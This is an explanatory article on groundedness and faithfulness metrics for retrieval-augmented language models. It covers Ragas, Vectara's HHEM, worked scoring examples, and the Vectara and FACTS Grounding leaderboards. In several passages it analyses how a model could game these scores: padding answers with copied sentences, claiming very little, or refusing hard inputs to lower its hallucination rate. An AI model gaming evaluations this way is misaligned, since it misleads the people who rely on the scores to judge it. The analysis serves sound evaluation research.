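# Groundedness metrics: scoring answers by their source documents rather than by the facts

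## What groundedness means and how it differs from truth

Groundedness is the degree to which the claims in a text follow from a particular document. The term is used mostly in work on language models, programs that learn the patterns of written language from very large amounts of text and then write text of their own. A model given only a question answers from what it absorbed in training, which papers call parametric knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. A groundedness metric scores the answer by comparing it only with those documents. It doesn't measure factuality, the degree to which claims are true of the world, because it can't check whether the documents are right.

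Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publishes a small model for scoring groundedness called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). It takes two texts and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the first supports the second. In the first example on its model card, the document is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". HHEM returns 0.0111. Vectara labels the pair "factual but hallucinated" and explains that such answers arise when a model writes from its training instead of the text it was given. The low score is correct under Vectara's definition of a hallucinated text as one that another text, the evidence, does not support. By the same definition, an answer of "Berlin" should score near 1.

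### Why score against a document at all

Checking whether an answer is true requires something to compare it with, such as a reference answer that someone has looked up beforehand for a quiz question. Nobody has a reference answer for the summary of a contract that a user uploaded this morning, or for most search queries. But the source document is always available, because the system has just fetched it, so a groundedness metric can score any output, including live traffic.

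Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2023) describes RAG as a move from closed-book to open-book answering, in which the model draws on supplied documents instead of its own knowledge. The notes to the company's public model ranking, *Hallucination Leaderboard*, add that judging an arbitrary response without a source would first require solving the hallucination problem, and presumably training a judge at least as large as the models under test.

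*Hallucination Leaderboard* treats the hallucination rate in summarization as a good analogue for a model's overall truthfulness. The 2023 post claims only that this rate helps estimate how accurate RAG systems are "when provided with accurate search results". Only the narrower claim is defensible, because groundedness leads to accuracy only to the extent that the documents are accurate, which the score doesn't measure.

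### The four cases

Support and truth can each hold or fail, which gives four combinations.

| Case | Source document | Claim in the answer | Groundedness metric | Factuality metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | A Wikipedia paragraph with George Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date of *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968) | Harrison was 25 when the album came out | Pass | Pass |
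| Supported but false | "The capital of France is Berlin" | The capital of France is Berlin | Pass | Fail |
| True but unsupported | "The capital of France is Berlin" | The capital of France is Paris | Fail | Pass |
| Unsupported and false | One sentence introducing Veeru Devgan as a Bollywood choreographer and director | Devgan directed the film *Zakhm* | Fail | Fail |

The Devgan claim is a real model output from Vectara's 2023 post. PaLM Chat, a Google model of the time, was told to summarize one sentence and stick to it, but it returned a paragraph of extra biography. It said that Devgan directed *Zakhm*, which is false because Mahesh Bhatt directed it, and that he is the father of the actor Ajay Devgn, which is true. A groundedness metric marks down both additions without distinguishing the false one from the true one.

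A claim can be true but unsupported because the source document doesn't address it, as with Devgan's children, or because the document contradicts it, as with Paris. The second case is a knowledge conflict, in which the document and the model's own knowledge give different answers. A model that writes "Paris" overrides its document, and the answer is right because the Berlin sentence is a counterfactual document (a text that someone has edited to state something false). If the document were this week's price list and the model relied on last year's prices, overriding it would produce a wrong answer. Both answers would get the same low score, but in the second case the score would catch a real error. The best reason to score answers against the document is that for prices, company policies and anything recent, the document is usually more accurate than the model's knowledge.

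Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results, give some idea of how often correctness and groundedness differ in practice. The AI company Oumi ran the queries of SimpleQA, a set of a bit over 4,000 factual questions with known answers, through Google in late 2025 and again in early 2026, and scored each overview for correctness and for support from its cited sources. With Google's Gemini 3 model, about 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. Accuracy rose from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

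Oumi checked whether every claim in an overview was supported, but it could check truth only for the question it asked, because that was all it had a reference answer for. A correct overview with one unsupported sentence counts as unsupported, and nobody checked whether that sentence was true. The result therefore does not mean that half of the overviews were true but unsupported in every detail. Oumi also could not see which text Google gave the model and assumed it was the cited fragments, so some of the unsupported claims may have had a source that Google did not show.

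Oumi found that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. Even if they supported every claim, the sources themselves could still be poor. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) treats the quality of the sources and the fidelity of the claims as separate research questions.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between groundedness and truth goes back to research on automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people annotate the two properties in separate rounds. They took 500 BBC articles and, for each, five one-sentence summaries, four by neural networks and one by the journalist. Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked hallucinations, the spans that the article did not support. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the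 article and extrinsic if it added something from outside. One article about a London mayoral election never gave the year, so "2016" in its summary was an extrinsic hallucination, even though the election was in 2016. In the second round, annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google Search, and they judged whether the summaries with hallucinations were true anyway.

The best system, a 2020 neural network called BERTS2S, wrote faithful summaries 26.9% of the time. Counting summaries that were unfaithful but true raised the figure to 34.7%. The BBC's journalists would rank below BERTS2S on groundedness alone. Only 23.1% of their summaries were faithful, largely because they included background that the article body did not contain.

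In machine summaries, however, over 90% of the unsupported additions (extrinsic hallucinations) were false, so a groundedness check was also a decent truth check. That rate probably reflected weak models more than anything about groundedness. Maynez and colleagues saw the share of true additions rise with pretraining on large amounts of text (6.6% for BERTS2S against 2.2% for a system without it), and current models contain far more factual knowledge than BERTS2S did.

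They held that a summarizer may add background knowledge as long as the result is factual, and they noted that the field had no consensus on this. They also assumed that the articles themselves were reliable. Faithful summaries skipped the second round and entered the final tally as faithful and/or factual without a fact-check, while a summary that contradicted its article counted as not factual. The results therefore could not reveal a summary that was supported by its article but false. The assumption is fair for BBC news but much weaker for pages that a search engine pulls from the open web.

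Maynez and colleagues also tried automatic scoring with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text can be inferred from another. Its scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.431 but with judgments of factuality at only 0.264. They also noted that a measure with no reference answer is easy to game, since a system can score well by copying the document's first sentence. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same criticism of current metrics, which report the share of a model's claims that have support, so a model can score well by claiming very little. It proposes a benchmark on Formula 1 race strategy that also counts omissions. This is possible because timing data provide a complete list of checkable facts for each of the 7,253 decisions, but few subjects have such a list.

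*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this property and calls it being Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The Harrison example comes from this paper and shows that the test allows some inference, since the Wikipedia paragraph gives two dates but no age. In another example, the passage gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The paper lists this as a hard case. The example shows that even a test of support needs some knowledge from outside the document.

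The words "According to" also make clear that a false claim can pass. "According to this document, the capital of France is Berlin" is a true sentence if the document says so. Rashkin and colleagues say that they avoid absolute judgments of factuality, that the quality of the source needs a separate measure, and that they treat the source as a reference that a real system might select for its trustworthiness. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the document was right, whereas Rashkin and colleagues leave that question to whoever picks the documents.

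*TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for automatic metrics that merges 11 existing datasets under a single yes-or-no label, requires a text to be faithful to its grounding text, whether or not it is true of the real world. *TRUE* argues that truth in general depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of the person judging, while consistency with a given text is a better-defined task. This is a sound argument for building a benchmark this way, but a less persuasive reason not to care about truth, because many claims, such as which city is the capital of France, don't depend on anyone's values.

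*TRUE* took in the 2,500 summaries from Maynez and colleagues but kept only the label for whether a summary contained hallucinations, so true additions and invented ones got the same label. Another of its datasets, VitaminC, starts from factual revisions to Wikipedia. Annotators compared a sentence before and after an edit and wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another claim for which the reverse holds. The correct label for a claim therefore depends on which version is the source, even though the facts haven't changed. In 2023, Vectara tested the first HHEM on nine of the *TRUE* datasets, leaving out VitaminC and one other because HHEM's base model had already been trained on them.

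### Conflicting uses of the same words

*TRUE* uses the words consistent, grounded, faithful and factual interchangeably. Much of the literature distinguishes them, so two papers can both report "hallucination" or "faithfulness" and measure different things.

The word "hallucination" has conflicting definitions. In Vectara's sense, "Paris" is the hallucination and "Berlin" is not. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking research, uses the word for text that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. By that definition, "Berlin" is the hallucination and "Paris" is not. Vectara's own terms are also inconsistent. Its *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source a Deep Dive* calls a response hallucinated if its HHEM score is 0.5 or lower and "factual" if it is higher. Under that rule "Paris" is not factual, though the model card calls it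 factual.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. The word came from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, then spread to summarization and later widened to cover anything false. In the paper's example, a model has a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on open-domain question answering might not.

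Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation declare a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In the Paris and Berlin example, "Paris" is the hallucination if the document takes precedence, and "Berlin" is if real-world facts do. This only partly matches Vectara's definition, because Liu and colleagues mark a claim that the reference world leaves open as unknown and don't count it as a hallucination on that basis alone, whereas for Vectara lack of support is enough. In their worked example of RAG, they also stipulate that the retrieved documents are factually correct.

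The meaning of "faithfulness" has shifted just as much. Two surveys, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the documents. That matches the distinction in Maynez and colleagues fairly well. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) instead defines a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to follow the user's instructions, and a factual hallucination as a statement that no text in the training data supports. The second definition is groundedness with the training data as the source document. Like other forms of groundedness, it does not count a falsehood as a hallucination if the source contains it.

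*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) gives "faithfulness" the meaning furthest from support by source documents. Its benchmark, RIKER, starts from a database of invented facts about leases, sales visits and staff reviews, and generates the documents from that database. "Faithfulness" means accuracy against the answer key on all questions where the model had enough information to answer correctly, including questions about people who do not exist, where the right reply is "Unknown". "Grounding" means accuracy on questions that a single document answers. Because the documents are generated from the answer key, they are always correct, so an answer they support cannot be false. The open-weight model GLM-4.5 scores 94.7% on faithfulness and 93.6% on grounding on the smallest document set. These scores measure accuracy when every document is correct,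 and they are not comparable with a "faithfulness" score that counts supported claims.

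## How a groundedness score is computed

Software can compute a groundedness score in two main ways. One is to prompt a general-purpose language model to list the claims in an answer and check each against the source document. Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, uses this method. The other is to give the document and the answer to a small classifier trained only for this comparison, such as Vectara's HHEM. In either case, the model that decides whether the document supports a claim is called the judge.

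### Checking an answer claim by claim

Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed *Ragas* to evaluate RAG systems without reference answers. Its faithfulness metric needs only the question, the retrieved text (the context) and the answer. It uses two prompts, which they sent to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k.

The splitting prompt contains the question, the answer and an instruction to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer", but not the context. The model needs the question because some answers mean little alone. In an example from *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese walk-through of the toolkit's prompts, the question is whether water freezes at 100 degrees and the answer is just "No". The model turns this into the statement that water does not freeze at 100 degrees.

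The verdict prompt contains the context and the list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a short explanation and then a yes if the context supports it or a no if it doesn't. If S is the set of statements and V is the subset that got a yes, the score is

F = |V| / |S|

or the share of the answer's claims that the judge found support for.

The toolkit's current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, still uses this formula. In its worked example, the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The context supports the country but not the date, so F = 1/2 = 0.5.

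The prompts have changed more than the formula. As of November 2025, the splitting prompt bans pronouns so that each statement makes sense on its own. The verdict is now 1 if the statement can be "directly inferred based on the context" and 0 if it can't. Both prompts also include examples. In one example, the context describes John, a computer science student who often works late in the library. The statement that he is majoring in biology gets a 0 because the context contradicts it, and so does the statement that he has a part-time job, because the context doesn't mention one. The statement that he is a dedicated student gets a 1, although the judge has to infer it from his habits.

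In another example, the context is one sentence about photosynthesis and the statement is "Albert Einstein was a genius". The example gives a verdict of 0 because the two are unrelated, although few people would call the statement false. Truth could most easily affect the score at this step, since the judge is a language model with information about Einstein from its training. The example teaches it to ignore that information.

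Other developers state more explicitly that a claim's truth does not affect its score. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* recommends telling the judge that a claim, even a true one, counts as supported only if the context states or directly implies it. DataRobot, which sells software for building AI applications, says in its documentation that its faithfulness benchmark intentionally scores a correct answer as a hallucination if the context does not contain that answer.

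Judges can't set aside all their knowledge, though. In the first code example on the Ragas documentation page, the answer says the first Super Bowl was on 15 January 1967. The context gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never uses the words "Super Bowl". The score shown is 1.0, which is sensible but requires the judge to know that both names refer to the same game.

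### A worked example with a wrong page

Suppose a RAG system retrieves a web page about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The page's one error is that it gives 1923, the year construction began, as the year the bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1932. The page correctly says that it is a steel arch bridge, that it carries road and rail traffic, and that it connects the city centre with the North Shore. The answers in the table all repeat those three correct claims and differ only in how they handle the year.

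| What the answer does about the year | Supported claims | Faithfulness | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 1923 from the page | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 3 of 4 |
| Leaves it out | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Reports the page's 1923, then corrects it to 1932 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 |
| Gives 1932 without comment | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 4 of 4 |
| Reports 1923, corrects it to 1932 and explains that construction began in 1923 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 6 of 6 |

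These scores assume a judge that applies the verdict prompt literally. In the third row, the extra supported claim is that the page gives 1923, which is true of the page. The only answer with a false claim ties for the highest score, and the last answer gets the lowest, though it would probably help a reader most because it resolves the error and explains where it came from.

On this page, the faithfulness metric rewards the only answer that would mislead a reader, although the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes faithfulness as especially crucial where accurate information is vital.

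In an answer with n claims, one unsupported correction lowers the score by 1/n, however much the correction matters. An answer that consists only of "It opened in 1932" scores 0, while a 20-claim answer with the same correction scores 0.95 if the source supports the other 19 claims. A model could therefore reduce the penalty for a correction, or for an invented claim, by adding sentences copied from the source.

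The score also depends on how the splitting model divides an answer into claims. If it turns "carries road and rail traffic" into two claims, the answer that simply gives 1932 scores 4/5, the same as the third row, instead of 3/4. Small differences between two answers' scores may therefore come only from the splitting.

The formula divides by the number of claims, so the score is undefined for an answer that makes none. In a Ragas example of a custom prompt for splitting answers into statements, an apology for being unable to answer produces an empty list. Langfuse recommends not counting hedges and admissions of ignorance as claims, because the judge would otherwise mark down honest answers. Whoever runs the evaluation still has to decide whether to score a refusal as 1, score it as 0 or leave it out of the average.

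The formula also has no rule for documents that disagree. The verdict prompt takes the context as a single text, so a developer whose search returns several passages has to join them. If a second page gives the correct 1932, a literal judge could find support for either year, and a model that answered 1932 would then score no higher than one that gave the wrong year.

Es and colleagues proposed two other metrics alongside faithfulness. For answer relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer could be answering, and the software averages their similarity to the real question. For context relevance, a model picks out the sentences of the context that help to answer the question, and the score is their share of all the sentences. If the question is when the bridge opened, the model would write similar questions for "1923" and "1932", so answer relevance is about the same for both.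 A context sentence with the wrong year is also as relevant as one with the right year. An answer of 1923 from the faulty page could therefore score well on all three metrics.

### What the WikiEval test covered

To validate the metrics, Es and colleagues built a dataset called WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the reported end of their model's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question from the introduction of each page and answered it using the introduction. To get a less faithful answer for comparison, they had ChatGPT answer the same question without the page. Two human annotators then picked the more faithful answer in each pair. They agreed in around 95% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

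The Ragas score matched the annotators' preferred answer with an accuracy of 0.95, about as often as the annotators had agreed with each other. Es and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10 reached 0.72, and asking it to choose the more faithful answer reached 0.54, barely better than chance. This is decent evidence that checking claims one at a time works better than asking for a single overall judgment, at least with a 2023 model. Part of the 0.72 may be due to ties, which Es and colleagues broke at random.

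The test was fairly easy, however. ChatGPT could hardly have known about the events without the page, so the weaker answer had to be a guess or a non-answer. The annotators only compared answers, so the 0.95 accuracy shows that the metric ranks a grounded answer above an ungrounded one, but not that a score of 0.8 means 80% of the claims have support. With 50 pairs, each pair changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

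WikiEval also never included a source with errors. Every less faithful answer came from withholding the page. As long as the Wikipedia introductions were accurate, the answer written from the page was both better supported and more accurate, so a judge could have done just as well by ignoring the page and relying on its own knowledge. Adding pages with deliberate errors would have separated checking an answer against its source from knowing the facts. By the definition of faithfulness, the annotators would have had to prefer the answer that repeated the error, and the test would have shown whether the judge did the same.

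### Classifiers trained on entailment

HHEM replaces both prompts with one pass through a small neural network. The user supplies the source document, called the premise, and the text to judge, called the hypothesis. According to the model card of the first version, Vectara's *Cross-Encoder for Hallucination Detection*, the network processes the two together and outputs a number z. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a score between 0 and 1.

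Vectara suggests treating scores below 0.5, meaning those with negative z, as likely hallucinations. This cut-off is a convention. When Vectara benchmarked the model in 2023 on SummaC, a collection of datasets about the consistency of summaries, it tuned a separate threshold for each dataset, as the benchmark's method prescribes. *TRUE* instead evaluates metrics across all possible thresholds using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. A developer who has to decide whether to show an answer to a user still needs a threshold, and 0.5 may not be the best one for their documents.

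A score of 0.75 from HHEM means something different from a Ragas faithfulness score of 0.75. Vectara's *HHEM v2* describes that version's score as a calibrated probability that the output as a whole is consistent with the input, so 0.8 means an 80% chance. A Ragas score of 0.75 means that the source supports three in four of the output's claims, so the output as a whole is inconsistent with the source.

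Vectara trained HHEM on pairs of texts that people had labelled, starting with datasets for textual entailment, also called natural language inference. A typical premise is "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane", which entails that a person is outdoors on a horse but not that a person is at a diner, ordering an omelette. Premises like this often can't be checked against the world, so the label can only describe how the two sentences relate.

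Vectara then trained the model further on three datasets closer to fact-checking, all of which *TRUE* also includes:

- FEVER contains claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
- VitaminC is the set of claims that annotators wrote from edits to Wikipedia sentences.
- PAWS consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, many of them made by swapping words around, and the labels record whether the two mean the same.

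An example from PAWS that *TRUE* reprints shows how little such labels depend on whether the source is true. In the input sentence, Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays drums on them. The second sentence swaps their roles, and the pair is labeled inconsistent. But Lee is best known as the drummer of Mötley Crüe, and Beinhorn is a record producer, so the input sentence is probably the scrambled one. If so, the label marks a true sentence as inconsistent with a false source, which is still the right label for teaching a model to compare texts.

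HHEM could have learned to score truth from these labels if annotators had recorded whether each claim was correct. In the training code on Vectara's model card, each example has only a source, a summary and a label for the pair. Labels based on truth might well have led HHEM to give "Paris" a high score against the Berlin sentence, and would have made it worse at detecting answers that depart from their documents.

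The newer open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, is built on Google's language model T5 and puts the two texts into a fixed template. According to Vectara's model card, the template begins "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" The task is therefore to determine whether the hypothesis is true assuming the premise is, without checking the premise itself.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* includes an example whose source, a film encyclopedia entry, describes the plot of *Boyhood* and some of its cast but doesn't name the director or the writer. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed it and that Linklater and Vanessa Taylor wrote it. HHEM-2.1 scores the summary at 0.2576, well under the threshold, while the first HHEM missed the additions and gave it 0.9788. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but he wrote it alone, so one addition is true and the other is partly false. The single score doesn't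 distinguish them. A claim-by-claim method would list them separately, but it would reject both because the source supports neither.

### Why the relation runs one way

Entailment depends on the order of the two sentences. "I am in California" supports "I am in United States", and HHEM-2.1-Open scores that pair at 0.6474. When the order is reversed, the score falls to 0.1290, because someone in the United States could be in any state. Vectara therefore warns users to put the source first. Cosine similarity, which Ragas uses to compare questions for answer relevance, is the same in either order, so it can't be used to distinguish a safe generalization from an invented detail.

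This direction also allows a model to score well with answers that contain very few claims. For example, the bridge answer that omits the year scores 1.00.

A false document can also support true claims. The faulty page says the bridge opened in 1923, which supports both "The bridge opened before the Second World War" and "The bridge opened in the 1920s." The first claim is true and the second is false, since the bridge opened in 1932, but a judge should pass both because they follow from the page.

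Because the procedure checks answers against the document, it also never tests the document itself. If a hundred models all answer 1932, contradicting the faulty page, each answer gets a low score and the page gets no score. A person who looked at the results might suspect an error in the source, but neither Ragas nor HHEM has a step for this.

### How the scores are combined

Other trained classifiers share HHEM's basic design but differ in how they handle long texts. AlignScore, from 2023, splits the document into chunks and the answer into sentences, scores each sentence against every chunk, and then averages the best score for each sentence. MiniCheck, from 2024, also scores an answer sentence by sentence, and its developers trained it partly on synthetic examples written with GPT-4. Neither classifier checks whether the document is correct. Because AlignScore keeps only the best score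 for each sentence, when two retrieved pages disagree, a sentence can score well if only one of them supports it.

In Vectara's 2023 benchmark, HHEM scored slightly higher than AlignScore on the nine *TRUE* datasets (0.872 against 0.838), but Vectara makes HHEM. Vectara ran AlignScore itself because it could not reproduce the much higher SummaC results that AlignScore's developers had reported.

How a method combines its judgments matters as much as the choice of judge. The bridge answer that simply gives 1932 has three supported claims and one unsupported, so Ragas's faithfulness metric gives it 0.75. Ragas also has a metric called Response Groundedness, described in its *Nvidia Metrics*, that doesn't split the answer into claims. A model rates the whole answer from 0 to 2 under two differently worded prompts, and the software halves the ratings and averages them. A rating of 1 means partially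 grounded, so the bridge answer should get 0.5, as would an answer with only one supported claim in four. DataRobot's benchmark gives each answer a single grade, 1.0 for grounded and 0.0 for hallucinated, and the bridge answer should get 0.0. HHEM should also score it low, since one wrong year makes the whole text inconsistent with the page. However, the *Boyhood* example shows that versions of HHEM can differ widely on such mixed texts.

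All of these numbers would describe the same answer to the same question from the same page. Readers can't interpret a "75% groundedness" figure without knowing whether it is a share of claims, a share of answers or a probability.

Speed is one reason to prefer a classifier. Vectara measured up to 35 seconds for Ragas with GPT-4 to judge a 4,096-token context (a token is a word or a piece of one), against 0.6 seconds for HHEM-2.1 on a consumer graphics card. Those timings date from 2024, and current language models may well be faster, but two calls to a large model will still take longer than one pass through a small network. Ragas does give a reason for each verdict, so a developer can see which claim failed, while HHEM gives only a number. The Ragas documentation also describes a hybrid in which a language model splits the answer into claims and HHEM judges each one, which keeps the list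 of claims but loses the written reasons.

### Replacing the document with a reference

Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics* describes a version of this procedure that takes truth into account, a metric called FactualCorrectness. Like the faithfulness metric, it breaks the answer into claims and checks them with a verdict prompt. The main difference is that it checks them against a reference answer supplied by the developer instead of the retrieved text. In the original paper's notation, faithfulness applies a verification function v(s, c) to each statement s and the context c. Checking against a reference r means computing v(s, r) instead.

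If the reference gives 1932, the bridge answer that copies 1923 now fails on the year, and the answer that corrects it passes. But such a metric can fail a true claim that is missing from the reference. The explanation that construction began in 1923 would fail unless the reference included it.

A related Ragas metric, answer correctness, also counts omissions. Its judge sorts statements into three groups: answer statements that the reference supports, answer statements that it doesn't, and reference statements that the answer left out. The bridge answer without a year would lose points here because the missing year falls into the last group.

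These metrics need a person or a trusted database to supply the right answer to each question, which is practical for a test set of a few hundred questions but usually not for live traffic.

The judge treats the reference the way it would treat a retrieved page. If the person who wrote the reference had copied 1923 from the same faulty web page, FactualCorrectness would also mark 1932 as an error.

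## What the Vectara and FACTS leaderboards rank

Vectara has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023, and Google launched one called FACTS Grounding in December 2024. Both give every model the same documents, use other models to judge whether each output is supported by them, and rank the models by how many outputs pass. But they set different tasks and treat refusals differently, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

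### Vectara's summarization test

By late 2025, many models had clustered at the top of Vectara's ranking, so it no longer separated them well. Vectara therefore replaced the 1,000 articles it had used with 7,731 new ones, which it keeps private. They come from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sports, and the longest have about 32,000 tokens. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a low-complexity text is a news article by someone who has panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a page from a chip manual about the pins that set the order in which a device tries its boot modes.

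Each model gets an article and a prompt to write a "concise and factual summary" using only the information in the passage. The prompt also includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must keep the tone of the passage and stay within 20% of its length. A commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary against its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

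The word "factual" in this prompt means faithful to the passage. A summary that repeats the panic attack article's figure of 18.1% for Americans with anxiety disorders should pass even if the figure is out of date. A model that replaced it with a newer figure from its training would break the rules and probably fail. A claim supported by the chip manual is less likely to be false, because the manufacturer decides what the pins do.

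The ban on inference is stricter than most definitions of groundedness. Rashkin and colleagues counted George Harrison's age as attributable to a paragraph that gave only two dates, but a model that worked out the age would violate Vectara's prompt. HHEM, which tests the models' output, might still pass the summary because the entailment data it learned from allow inference.

### Why refusals have their own column

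A model may also decline to summarize when the content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, using a fixed sentence from the prompt, "I am unable to summarize this text." Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate beside it, the percentage of articles that the model summarized.

Without the answer rate, a model could improve its position by refusing hard articles. Suppose a model hallucinates on 5% of the low-complexity articles and 20% of the high-complexity ones. If it summarizes everything, its rate is about 12.6%. If it refuses every high-complexity article, its hallucination rate falls to 5%, although its summaries are no better. Its answer rate also falls, to 49%, which reveals the refusals.

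Counting refusals as hallucinations would keep models from lowering their hallucination rate by refusing. But a refusal invents nothing, and it is the right response to a garbled text. Reporting the hallucination rate and the answer rate separately is better, although readers then have to look at both. Vectara's launch charts included only models that answered at least 95% of the time, which limits how much a model can gain by refusing. A model with a hallucination rate of 13.6% could still lower it to about 9% by refusing 5% of the articles, but only if it could tell in advance exactly which summaries would fail.

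The prompt doesn't allow a model to refuse because the article is wrong. A model that detects an error can repeat it or leave it out, but pointing out the error would break the prompt's rules.

Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries. Length doesn't affect the ranking, so a model isn't penalized for writing very short summaries.

### What the launch results showed

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, at 3.3%. Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a 13.6% rate and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

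Chance can't explain the gap. If both Gemini models summarized nearly every article, HHEM flagged about 250 of Flash-Lite's summaries and about 1,050 of Gemini 3 Pro's. The sampling error on either rate is then less than one percentage point. Systematic mistakes by HHEM could explain part of the gap, because a larger dataset doesn't reduce them.

Vectara describes several of the models above 10% as "thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such models may draw more conclusions of their own, which the prompt forbids, or models with more knowledge may have more to add. Vectara did not test either explanation, but it found that rates rose with the complexity of the articles and, in general, with their length.

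Flash-Lite ranks above Gemini 3 Pro in these results, but that is little reason to think it knows more facts. The ranking is useful for choosing a model to condense documents without adding to them, and a small model may well be better for that job. It is much less useful for choosing a model to answer questions without a source document.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that covers a wider range of tasks. It has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each consists of a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. In one prompt, the user mentions a sister in New York and asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job now. The document is about 1,100 tokens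 long and describes such a robot.

Human raters wrote the requests, which include summaries, questions and rewriting tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The researchers then reviewed all the examples by hand and removed creative-writing tasks, requests that needed expert knowledge or mathematics, and PDFs that text recognition had made unreadable. The checks they list cover whether the documents are legible and the requests suitable, but not whether the documents are correct.

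A judge labels each whole response "accurate" if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and "not accurate" if even one informative claim lacks it. Two of the three original judges worked best when instructed to label the response sentence by sentence. The sample document in those instructions says that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" gets the label "contradictory", "Bananas are cheaper than apples" gets "unsupported", and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. Either of the first two sentences would make the whole response "not accurate".

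This rule makes the score depend heavily on response length. If each claim a model makes has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 30 claims passes only 55% of the time. A model can therefore score 55% on FACTS Grounding even when a very high share of its claims are supported, so comparing that result with a Ragas faithfulness score of 0.55 would be seriously misleading.

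A strict rule about unsupported claims encourages evasive answers, so FACTS has a second check. Judges decide whether the response addresses the request, and a response that doesn't is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". In the original version, a response was disqualified only if all three judges found it ineligible. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

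Vectara leaves refusals out of its calculation, while under FACTS a refusal would normally fail the second check and lower the score.

The eligibility check tests whether a response is useful, not whether it is true. In the version that worked best, the judges saw the user's request but not the document, and decided only whether the response answered the request. Suppose the document is the faulty page that dates the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1923, and the user asks when the bridge opened. Only a response that gives 1923 can pass, because one that leaves out the year is ineligible and one that gives the true year, 1932, contains an ungrounded claim.

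### The rule against outside knowledge

Jacovi and colleagues state the rule behind this outcome while answering the objection that models may have seen their web documents in training, which would spoil many benchmarks. They reply that the requests are new, that every leading model has trained on web data, and that the score does not measure what a model has memorized. They write that a model must not bring in external knowledge, "even if conflicting with the context document", and should not draw on its training to fulfil the request.

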